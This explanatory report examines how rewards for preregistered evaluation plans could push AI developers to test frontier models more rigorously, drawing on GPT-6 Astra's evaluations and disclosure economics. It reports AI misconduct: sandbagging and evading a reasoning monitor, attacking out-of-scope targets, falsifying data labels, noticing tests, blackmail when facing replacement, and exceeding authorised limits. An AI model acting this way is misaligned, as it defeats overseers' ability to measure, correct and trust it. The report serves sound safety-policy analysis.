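# Incentives for AI developers to test the safety of their models rigorously before release

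## What is tested before release, and what a reward could be paid for

Pre-deployment safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and weak safeguards before release. Most companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do some of this testing and describe it at release in a document called a system card. Laws in some places require part of this work. Otherwise, the developer decides what to test, how hard to try and what to publish. A bad finding also hurts the developer, since it can delay a product for weeks. One proposed remedy is to reward developers for evaluation plans that independent judges assess before anyone knows the results.

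### The main kinds of test

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do things that would help somebody cause serious harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software or rescuing a failed virology experiment. The cheapest tests are sets of questions graded automatically. In more demanding tests, evaluators connect the model to software tools and give it a long task. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses both kinds of test. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from about 2024, advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because they do not mirror how people use a model.

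A model may be capable of harm without being inclined to cause it. Propensity tests therefore measure how often a model deceives the user, sabotages a task or ignores a restriction when placed in a situation where doing so would be convenient.

Safeguards need separate tests. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor for misuse. Human testers or other AI models then look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around these protections.

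Human uplift studies come closest to measuring misuse directly. Volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model and some with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and evaluators compare how well they do. These studies take a long time and need careful design, so UK AISI considers it impractical to run them in every domain. They are most useful for working out what score on a quicker test should cause concern.

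### From framework to system card: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The plan for its tests was based on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, which sets capability levels for several categories of risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

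On 7 August OpenAI announced that its internal evaluations could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the weeks that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that test material may have been in the training data (contamination), so they built a replacement from 20 severe and more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that the software's maintainers had not known about. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser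 and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

On 1 September OpenAI said it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI also chose the tests and thresholds, and the biology chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much such choices can affect the result. On 322 virology questions, the company set an indicative threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra reached 55.78%. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80%, and whether Astra reached it depends on how refusals are scored. Astra scored 63.33% if a refusal earns nothing and 90% if it counts as a success, on the reasoning that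 a model trained to refuse may know more than it reveals. OpenAI relied on the higher, more cautious figure and treated Astra as "High", the level below Critical. For the Critical level in biology, it replaced two of its three older tests with three new ones, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests now in use.

These decisions may well be sound, but a less careful developer could make similar ones after seeing the scores. In a close case, any one of them could move a model across the threshold.

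OpenAI published the system card on release day and has since revised it. On 9 September the company added cautions about its alignment results and removed a comparison plot that it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

Anthropic tests its Claude models under its own policy and also decides how far an earlier assessment applies to a new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes, as part of the safety case, a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed.

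### What makes an evaluation rigorous

An evaluation is rigorous if it would probably find a serious hazard in a model that had one. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so judging rigour means looking at the features of testing that raise it.

The measure has to be valid, meaning it must capture the ability or tendency in question. Two tests of Astra illustrate how hard this is. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a honeypot, a vulnerable system that was not part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. UK AISI built a different simulation, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more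 explicitly. A developer that ran only the honeypot test would have reported no attacks by Astra. OpenAI cautions that two planted targets give limited evidence about other tasks. UK AISI's figure is also uncertain, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

Testers also have to work hard at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. They can refine prompts, supply tools, train the model further on similar tasks or break its safeguards. A low score after weak elicitation is little evidence that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell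 from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many test runs. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At Astra's rate, a test of 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of missing the behaviour.

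Decision rules should be set before the results are known. UK AISI says its long-term aim is to define in advance which results would count as crossing each capability threshold. The refusals in Astra's biology test are a typical case for such a rule, since either way of counting them is defensible if chosen in advance, but someone who already knows the results could choose the more convenient one.

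Lastly, outsiders need a full report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. Their checklist asks, among other things:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- which safeguards were active during the test, and how the testers elicited the model's abilities;
- how many runs there were, and how uncertain the scores are;
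- what evidence would have falsified the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this beforehand;
- how much time the staff had to interpret the results before deployment.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that they grade how well developers report their tests, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could do well on the checklist by describing a poor evaluation perfectly.

No settled standard yet covers all of this testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft practices for automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practice as "only beginning to emerge". In July, an international network of government institutes published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation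 of results, the areas where the Astra evaluations were hardest to understand. Anyone assessing evaluation plans today would have to rely heavily on expert judgment.

### Outside evaluators

Developers invite some outside organisations to test models before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed this practice as of December 2025, using published literature and, where there was none, their own experience. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the field's growth but also first-hand knowledge of its working conditions.

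Those conditions were poor. Most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. The few with early access rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days, while certification in aviation takes months. They also faced low rate limits and model updates that invalidated results halfway through a test. Their contracts were confidential and negotiated case by case, and the developer could influence the scope and timing of the tests and what the evaluators could publish. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in this work, 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside testers, Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently, and the reviewers knew of no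 outside pre-deployment testing of Chinese models.

The Astra card of September 2026 shows progress on some of these points. OpenAI names its outside evaluators and publishes unfavourable findings about the model. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which outsiders had rarely if ever seen at the time of the review. But Apollo still had only three days for testing, two of them with this fuller access. In 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was probably being tested. Because of these remarks and the short time, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. UK AISI could not complete its agent-based tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring.

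Anthropic also reported that outside testing of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by METR, another non-profit evaluator, was consistent with its own conclusion about the models' ability to automate AI research. Both developers have established outside testing, so their practices are weak evidence about companies that do less of it.

### Paying for the plan, the execution or the result

A foundation, an insurer or a government that wants better testing of a model like Astra can pay for the test plan, the work of carrying out the tests, or the findings.

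To be paid for a testing plan, the developer would submit it before testing begins. The plan might specify which hazards to look for, how refusals would be scored and which scores would cross a threshold. It might also commit the developer to 10,000 runs where the behaviour is likely to be rare, four weeks for outside evaluators and publication of everything that is safe to publish. Judges would assess the plan before anyone knew the results. If they approved it and the developer followed it, the developer would receive the reward whatever the tests showed.

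Payment for execution would reward testing that has been done. A sponsor could offer the developer a fixed sum for each week that an outside evaluator spends with the unreleased model, and check the access logs before paying. This might have given Apollo more than three days. The number of weeks is easy to verify but doesn't guarantee quality, since a developer could collect the full amount for a month spent running a contaminated benchmark.

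A reward for the result depends on what the evaluation finds or on what happens after release. An insurer might offer a pass bonus, such as a lower premium if a model stays below the Critical level in cybersecurity. A government might instead offer a finding bounty, which pays the developer for each serious flaw it finds and reports, or hold back a payment until the model has been in use for a year without a serious incident. A developer can earn a pass bonus because its model is safe or because its test was too weak to find problems. Under a finding bounty, a developer that thoroughly tests a safe model could earn nothing.

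A reward for the plan does not depend on whether the test results are good or bad. It still requires a check on execution, since a developer that abandons its plan should not be paid. Its weakness is that judges can approve a careful plan for a test that misses the hazard, and the developer then earns as much as if the test had found it. The central question is therefore whether paying for the plan would produce more rigorous testing than paying for the result.

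## Why a developer may test less than the public would want

To judge whether a reward improves testing, we need to know how much a developer would test without it. Testing costs money, and so does finding a hazard, though overlooking one may cost the developer more. A developer that weighs these costs has good reason to do some testing, but it will probably stop earlier than the public would like, because other people bear part of the damage when it misses a hazard.

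### A numerical example

Suppose a new AI model contains a serious hazard with probability p = 0.2, and its developer chooses how rigorously to test it. Rigour, r, is the probability that testing finds the hazard if there is one, from 0 (no testing) to 1 (testing that never misses). The numbers in this example are invented, and the unit of cost could be a million dollars.

Testing costs 10r², so each equal increase in r costs more than the last. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.1, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 costs 1.9. If the developer finds a hazard, it loses B = 60, with 50 spent on the fix and 10 lost to bad publicity. If it misses the hazard, it eventually loses L = 100 through lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs, and society as a whole, including the developer, loses H = 150.

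The developer's expected payoff is therefore:

−10r² − p·r·B − p(1 − r)·L

The developer's expected total cost is the sum of the cost of testing, the expected cost of finding a hazard and the expected cost of missing one. This total is lowest at the value of r where a little more testing costs as much as it saves. As r rises, the cost of testing grows at a rate of 20r. The expected loss from hazards falls at a rate of p(L − B) = 0.2 × 40 = 8, because the developer saves 40 whenever it finds a hazard it would otherwise have missed. Setting 20r equal to 8 gives r = p(L − B)/20 = 0.4.

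A hazard found before release costs society only 50. Bad publicity hurts the developer, but customers who leave can spend their money elsewhere, so the bad publicity is not treated as a loss to society in this example. Finding a hazard instead of missing it saves society 150 − 50 = 100, and the same calculation gives r = 0.2 × 100/20 = 1.

| Rigour (r) | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society | Hazardous models released unnoticed, per 100 models |
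|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 6 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Moving from 0.4 to 1 would save society 3.6 per model but also cost the developer 3.6, so a developer that cares only about profit will not do it unprompted. No real test finds every hazard, and the ideal is exactly 1 only because of the numbers chosen here. Other numbers would change the size of the gap, but it exists whenever finding a hazard saves the developer less than it saves society.

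### Where the gap comes from

Most of the gap in the example comes from the 50 of damage that the developer does not pay for. If it had to pay the full 150, it would raise r from 0.4 to 0.9. Removing the bad publicity instead would raise r only to 0.5.

A developer may lose less than the total damage its model causes, for several reasons. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI systems often harm people who are not customers. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, for example, may have no dealings with the company whose model the attackers used. Some harms, such as declining trust in online information, are so diffuse that a court could hardly attribute them to one company. A very large disaster could also cost more than the developer or its insurer can pay. If a company worth $100 million causes $150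 million in damage, it can lose at most $100 million, so it has little reason to worry about the rest.

Customers could punish careless developers by buying elsewhere only if they knew which models were unsafe. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to aviation software, whose safety customers cannot check for themselves. Waiting for accidents to reveal unsafe models is a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks.

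A developer may also underestimate the danger. If it believes that p is 0.1 when it is actually 0.2, it chooses r = 0.2, half the rigour that would best serve its own interests.

How much a developer tests depends on the difference between the cost of missing a problem (L) and the cost of finding one (B). If bad publicity cost 50 instead of 10, B would equal L and the developer would not test at all. Delay also weakens the incentive to test, particularly when a rival can take the lost sales.

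### When silence counts as bad news

Published test results would help customers choose safer models, and according to a classic argument, companies will publish them voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted. If the label is blank, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller can do no better than reveal the true number.

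In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If buyers can tell that he is withholding something, they assume it is very unfavourable, so he does best to tell them everything. By this logic, a developer known to have run a cybersecurity test could not gain by withholding the score.

The argument fails when buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any information. Suppose that half the apple sellers never counted, and that every number of apples is equally likely. A blank label might now come from a seller who never counted, whose box holds 50 apples on average. Sellers who counted and found few apples can leave their labels blank too, and buyers cannot tell the two groups apart. This lowers the number of apples buyers expect from a blank label, but only to about 41, so every seller who counted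 fewer than that stays silent. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that this kind of pooling makes it wrong for buyers to assume that every silent seller has something to hide.

Outsiders usually know that a large AI developer has run some tests, but they have much more trouble finding out how much effort it put into them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Some of the badly described tests may have been good, but readers could not tell from the reports.

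A weak test is especially hard to spot when it finds nothing. For models that might cause harm on their own initiative, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) finds no clear way at present to show that testers have adequately elicited a model's capabilities. A careless developer with a dangerous model can therefore publish the same reassuring score as a careful developer with a safe one. Even insiders can find it hard to follow what their company does. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete in April 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through.

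Developers' freedom to choose their own tests adds to the problem. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, modelled sellers who decide both how to test an asset and what to disclose. They found that pass/fail certificates would probably dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve on this by raising the pass standard. Statements that a model stayed below a risk threshold look rather like these certificates. They leave out how close the model came to the threshold, although a system card may give the underlying scores.

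The numerical example includes no extra sales for a developer that tests more rigorously because customers cannot pay for a value of r that they cannot see.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A government could require developers to publish their safety test results. This would stop them from hiding bad results, but it would also make them less eager to test.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Consumers cannot see whether a firm has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and withhold bad news. Silence loses them some sales, but fewer than disclosing the bad news would. If disclosure is compulsory, firms cannot withhold bad news, so the information is worth less to them and fewer acquire it. Either rule can be better for society, because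 compulsory disclosure gives the public more of what firms know but can also lead firms to learn less.

In the numerical example, the developer loses 10 from bad publicity because its findings become public. If it could fix a hazard quietly, B would be 50 and it would choose r = 0.5. A duty to publish lowers r to 0.4, which raises the number of hazardous models released unnoticed from 10 to 12 per 100. In return, the public learns about the hazards in the eight models the developer catches, and other developers can check for the same problems.

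Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller will test and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. Their model assumes that testing is free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding a bad result. When authorities can enforce a duty to disclose, buyers infer that a silent seller has not tested, so the seller can credibly claim not to know the product's quality. Testing a frontier model is expensive, so the finding does not apply exactly, but a developer with a duty to disclose could make the same claim.

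Not all economists see a reduction in testing as a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Some information only helps its owner strike a better bargain, so society gains nothing from the money spent gathering it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that the case for a duty weakens when sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers usually do, since they have trained the model and may have used it internally for weeks. Their tests can also protect people who will never buy the product, which makes extra testing more valuable than if it affected only the buyer and seller.

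Polinsky and Shavell show that if a firm must compensate consumers for all harm, however careful it was, consumers no longer need to know the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. This result depends on full compensation, which is doubtful for the largest AI risks.

The authorities could also require the tests themselves. A duty to publish would do no damage if a regulator could perfectly control what firms investigate, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American safety rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but no heavier. Mattress makers must test whether their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A law that required a particular AI benchmark could leave similar gaps, and a developer could comply without trying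 hard to elicit the model's capabilities. A duty to publish therefore works best when developers have some other reason to investigate thoroughly.

### Pressures on testing at AI companies

The best-known report of shortened testing appeared in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently received only days to evaluate OpenAI's models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares this with six months for GPT-4. It adds that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to the newspaper's sources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless". Some researchers also said that the company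 no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

These accounts all come from one newspaper's anonymous sources. When Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. A shorter test is also not always weaker, since a company can automate work that once took months. Still, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the complaint about time was not unique to 2025.

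The framework that OpenAI updated that month allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision concerns safeguards, not testing, but a test does less good if the developer no longer has to act on the results.

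In the same revision, OpenAI downgraded persuasion and deception as risks. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called this a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. An outside safety researcher told Fortune that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders can't easily tell which is right.

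Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer thinks it would lose too much by acting on a bad safety finding when competitors are close behind.

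Testing can also bring a developer bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario in which it was about to be replaced. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", which didn't mention that Anthropic had built the scenario as a test. A developer that had never run the test would have had nothing to report. It is unclear whether Anthropic lost any customers because of the story, so the case supports the idea that publicity from testing can hurt a developer but doesn't show how much.

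### Reasons to find faults early

Developers also have strong commercial reasons to test. A fault is usually cheaper to repair before customers have built products around the model. Businesses that rely on the model want to avoid accidents, as do insurers that cover the damage. In the numerical example, L already includes these motives, and they are why the developer tests at all. If L fell from 100 to 60, the developer would choose r = 0.

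Delaney, Guest and Williams argue in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that a good reputation for safety probably helps companies attract talented staff and customers. They examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and nine were about safety evaluations. Some safety work also pays for itself by making the product more useful.

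Many employees care about the consequences of their work, so Askell and colleagues describe the purely profit-driven company as a worst case. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, delaying a release for testing may hurt developers less than they fear.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence that companies will make large sacrifices for safety. In August OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

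Later that year OpenAI went further and abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

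These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that developers test only for show. But OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and an incident like that makes the consequences of missing a hazard much easier to imagine. If it raised L in the numerical example from 100 to 140, the developer would double its rigour to 0.8, although the effect might fade as people forget the incident.

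Delays also reveal only the hazards that developers find. At r = 0.4, the developer in the example would catch a serious hazard in 8 of every 100 models and could truthfully cite each as proof that its testing works. It would still unknowingly release another 12 hazardous models.

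## How a reward for a committed evaluation plan would work

Rewards for evaluation plans have a precedent in science. Researchers preregister a study by recording a time-stamped plan of its questions, methods and decision rules before running it. Between 2015 and 2018 the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes open research, ran the *Preregistration Challenge*, which offered 1,000 prizes of $1,000 to researchers who registered a plan, followed it and published the results. A scheme for AI developers could copy much of this procedure but change two parts of it. The Center checked only whether plans were complete, not whether they were good, and it paid only after a journal had published the article.

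### From the call to the payment

The sponsor first publishes a call that states the hazards plans must cover, the standard they must meet, the size of the award and the deadline. Developers that enter declare what they already know about the model. Entrants to the Challenge also had to state whether their data already existed and who had seen them. A ban on all prior knowledge would disqualify almost every AI developer, but the sponsor could exclude tests that the developer has already run. This step fails if the call comes after the developer has finished testing, or if the sponsor leaves the most serious hazard off the list.

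The developer then submits its plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for AI evaluations that could serve as a template. Evaluators state the purpose of the test, justify the method, specify the analysis and deposit the plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect any data. The sponsor then has a fixed document, perhaps with a confidential annex. In a 2016 contest for political scientists, described by Allen-West and Lupia, entrants had to register their designs before the organisers of a large election survey released the data. An AI sponsor could similarly hold back the test questions until the developer has registered its plan.

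Plans are often too vague to bind anyone. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) scored 105 registered plans on how firmly they settled 29 choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing their data. Each choice was scored from 0 (left open) to 3 (settled, with an explicit promise not to deviate). Free-form plans had a median score of 0.57. Plans in the Challenge's format, which had 26 detailed questions and a check for completeness, had a median of 0.81, and the best reached only 1.47. Two people reading the same plan agreed on how many hypotheses it contained just 14% of the time. Researchers chose their own format, so the detailed format may have scored higher partly because more careful people chose it. But it tended to do best on the choices it asked about, so a sponsor should ask outright how the developer will count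 refusals or treat a crashed run.

Judges score the plan against a published rubric, without access to any results, and return it with comments. Most applicants to the Prereg Challenge won approval after one resubmission, according to the Center for Open Science's *Looking Back on the Prereg Challenge and Forward To More Credible Research* (2019). Comments could be especially useful for an AI test, since a judge can point out that 100 runs are too few while the developer still has time to run 10,000. Reviewing takes a lot of work, though. The Center had planned to use outside reviewers, but after legal advice about applicants' privacy, its own staff had to review more than 3,000 plans. They usually finished each one within two working days because they checked only for completeness. Judging whether a virology test is valid takes longer, and a developer that hopes to release its model next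 month may not wait for the review.

If the plan passes, the sponsor makes an award in principle, which is a written promise to pay the developer a fixed sum for carrying out the plan, whatever the tests show. The sponsor could pay part of the sum immediately to cover computing costs. An independent party should hold the money so that the sponsor can't back out after an embarrassing result.

The developer, or an outside evaluator, now runs the tests on the version of the model named in the plan and logs every run and every departure from the plan. Some departures are unavoidable because software fails and developers update their models. The Center advised researchers to write if-then rules in advance. An AI plan could require the developer to repeat a test on a version without refusal training if the model refuses more than 5% of questions. The plan also needs a rule for stopping early. A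 developer that halts a test because its model has started attacking real computers should not lose the award for leaving runs unfinished.

Afterwards, the developer reports the result of every planned test and labels any extra tests as unplanned. The Center gives the example of a researcher who plans 100 tests and gets five positive results. Chance alone could produce those five, so an article that discussed only them would mislead readers. In biology and cybersecurity, however, a full public report could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

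Finally, someone checks the logs and the report against the plan, and the sponsor pays. Winners of the Challenge needed a published article to be paid, so their prizes still depended partly on how journals received the results, and studies often spent years in review. Paying AI developers on a model's release would be worse, because a developer that found a serious hazard and cancelled the model would lose its award. The award would then become a bonus for passing the tests. The sponsor should therefore pay when the developer files the report, even if the model is never released.

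### What the judges would score

McCaslin and colleagues grade each item on their checklist as satisfied (1 point), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). To see whether their wording led to consistent grades, they had five people score two real reports using a draft of the checklist. A sponsor could grade evaluation plans on the same scale. Because the checklist covers only reporting, the rubric below also covers the quality of the test, the action the developer promises and the safety of the test.

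| Criterion | Earns a full point | Earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause the harm, how, and which ability of the model they would need | "We will test for biological risk" |
| Validity | Evidence that the score reflects the dangerous ability and that the model has not trained on the questions | A familiar public benchmark, with no explanation |
| Elicitation budget | Staff time, computing, tools and further training that match what a serious attacker could spend | "Standard prompting" |
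| Sample size | A calculation showing that the test would probably reveal the hazard | A round number with no calculation |
| Thresholds | A score for each conclusion, with rules for refusals and margins of error | Interpretation after the test |
| Promised action | A specific step for each possible result | "We will consider appropriate safeguards" |
| Containment | How the test could cause harm, and who can stop it | An assumption that the test environment is secure |

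Containment is on the list because of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and because a sponsor should not pay for a test that is more dangerous than the hazard it is meant to detect.

### A sample plan for a biology test

The following plan is invented, and its questions concern ordinary laboratory work.

- Threat model: a small group with undergraduate training wants to produce a known pathogen but keeps failing at laboratory technique. The worrying ability is expert-level help with failed experiments.
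- Validity: virologists write 240 unpublished questions about harmless experiments that went wrong, and a second expert checks each answer. In a trial before the test, other virologists average 50%, and science undergraduates with a search engine average 35%.
- Elicitation budget: two specialists spend four weeks on a version of the model without refusal training. They try different prompts, give the model a library of scientific papers and train it further on similar questions. They choose the best method using practice questions, never the test itself.
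- Sample size: with 240 questions, a score of around 40% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.
- Thresholds: any remaining refusal counts as a correct answer. If the top of the margin is below 35%, the developer concludes that the model lacks the ability. If the top reaches 50%, the developer treats the model as having it. Anything in between is unresolved.
- Promised action: if the model lacks the ability, the developer may release it with its usual safeguards. If the result is unresolved, the developer runs a human uplift study first. If the model has the ability, the developer withholds it until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get past its biology safeguards and failed.
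- Containment: the test runs on computers without an internet connection, and only six named employees can use the version without refusal training. An outside observer can stop the test.

Under these rules, a score of 27% would clear the model and a score of 38% would lead to an uplift study. A score of 46% would trigger the strictest action, even though the average expert scored slightly higher.

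Judges might give this plan 6 points out of 7. They might take off half a point for validity, because answering written questions is not the same as guiding a beginner through an experiment, and another half for elicitation, because a determined group might spend more than four weeks on it.

A plan can earn a high total score despite a weakness that makes its test likely to miss the hazard. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of covering the right ability, an 80% chance of drawing it out of the model and a 95% chance of including enough runs to detect it. The test then has about a 61% chance of finding the hazard. If poor elicitation cuts the chance of drawing the ability out to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 8%, however many questions the test contains. A sponsor should therefore reject any plan that scores zero on any criterion.

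### What the reward does to the developer's choice

In the numerical example, a developer without a reward chooses r = 0.4, and the public would be best served by r = 1. Suppose for now that judges can read r off a plan exactly and that the developer follows the plan. If the sponsor pays w for each unit of rigour, the developer's expected payoff becomes:

−10r² − p·r·B − p(1 − r)·L + w·r

With the reward, additional testing is worth 8 + w per unit of r to the developer, up from 8. Setting the marginal cost of testing, 20r, equal to 8 + w gives r = 0.4 + w/20. Setting w = 12 brings the developer to r = 1 and costs 12 per model.

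A threshold award, which pays a fixed sum for any plan that meets a set standard, is much cheaper. The developer's expected cost is 18.4 at r = 0.4 and 22.0 at r = 1, so an award slightly above the difference of 3.6 gives it a reason to enter. In general, raising rigour from 0.4 to r increases the developer's expected cost by 10(r − 0.4)².

| Target rigour | Threshold award needed | Rate per unit needed (w) | Total paid at that rate | Hazardous models released unnoticed, per 100 |
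|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 | 9.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 12 | 12.0 | 0 |

Paying by the unit costs the sponsor more because the sponsor pays for the first 0.4, which the developer would have done for nothing, and pays the same price for every unit, although the early ones are cheap. Moving from 0.4 to 1 reduces the expected damage to people outside the company by 6 per model. That is more than the threshold award of 3.6, but only half of the 12 the sponsor would pay by the unit.

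A threshold award has no effect if the sponsor sets it too low. If the sponsor offers 3 for a plan with r = 1, the developer stays at r = 0.4. By contrast, a per-unit reward of 10, which is 2 less than r = 1 requires, would still move the developer to r = 0.9. A sponsor that knows little about developers' costs might start with a modest standard, since an award of just 0.9 is enough to halve the number of hazardous models that slip through.

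Either reward is the same whatever the tests find. A developer whose tests reveal a serious hazard receives 3.6, and so does a developer whose equally rigorous tests find nothing.

The cost of finding a hazard (B) still deters testing because the award does not refund it. An award of 2.5 would be enough for r = 1 if bad publicity cost the developer nothing, but the award would have to be 10 if it cost 50. The scheme could also raise B, since entrants have to report everything. If B rose from 10 to 20 for entrants, the award would have to rise from 3.6 to 5.6.

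### Paying developers that would have tested well anyway

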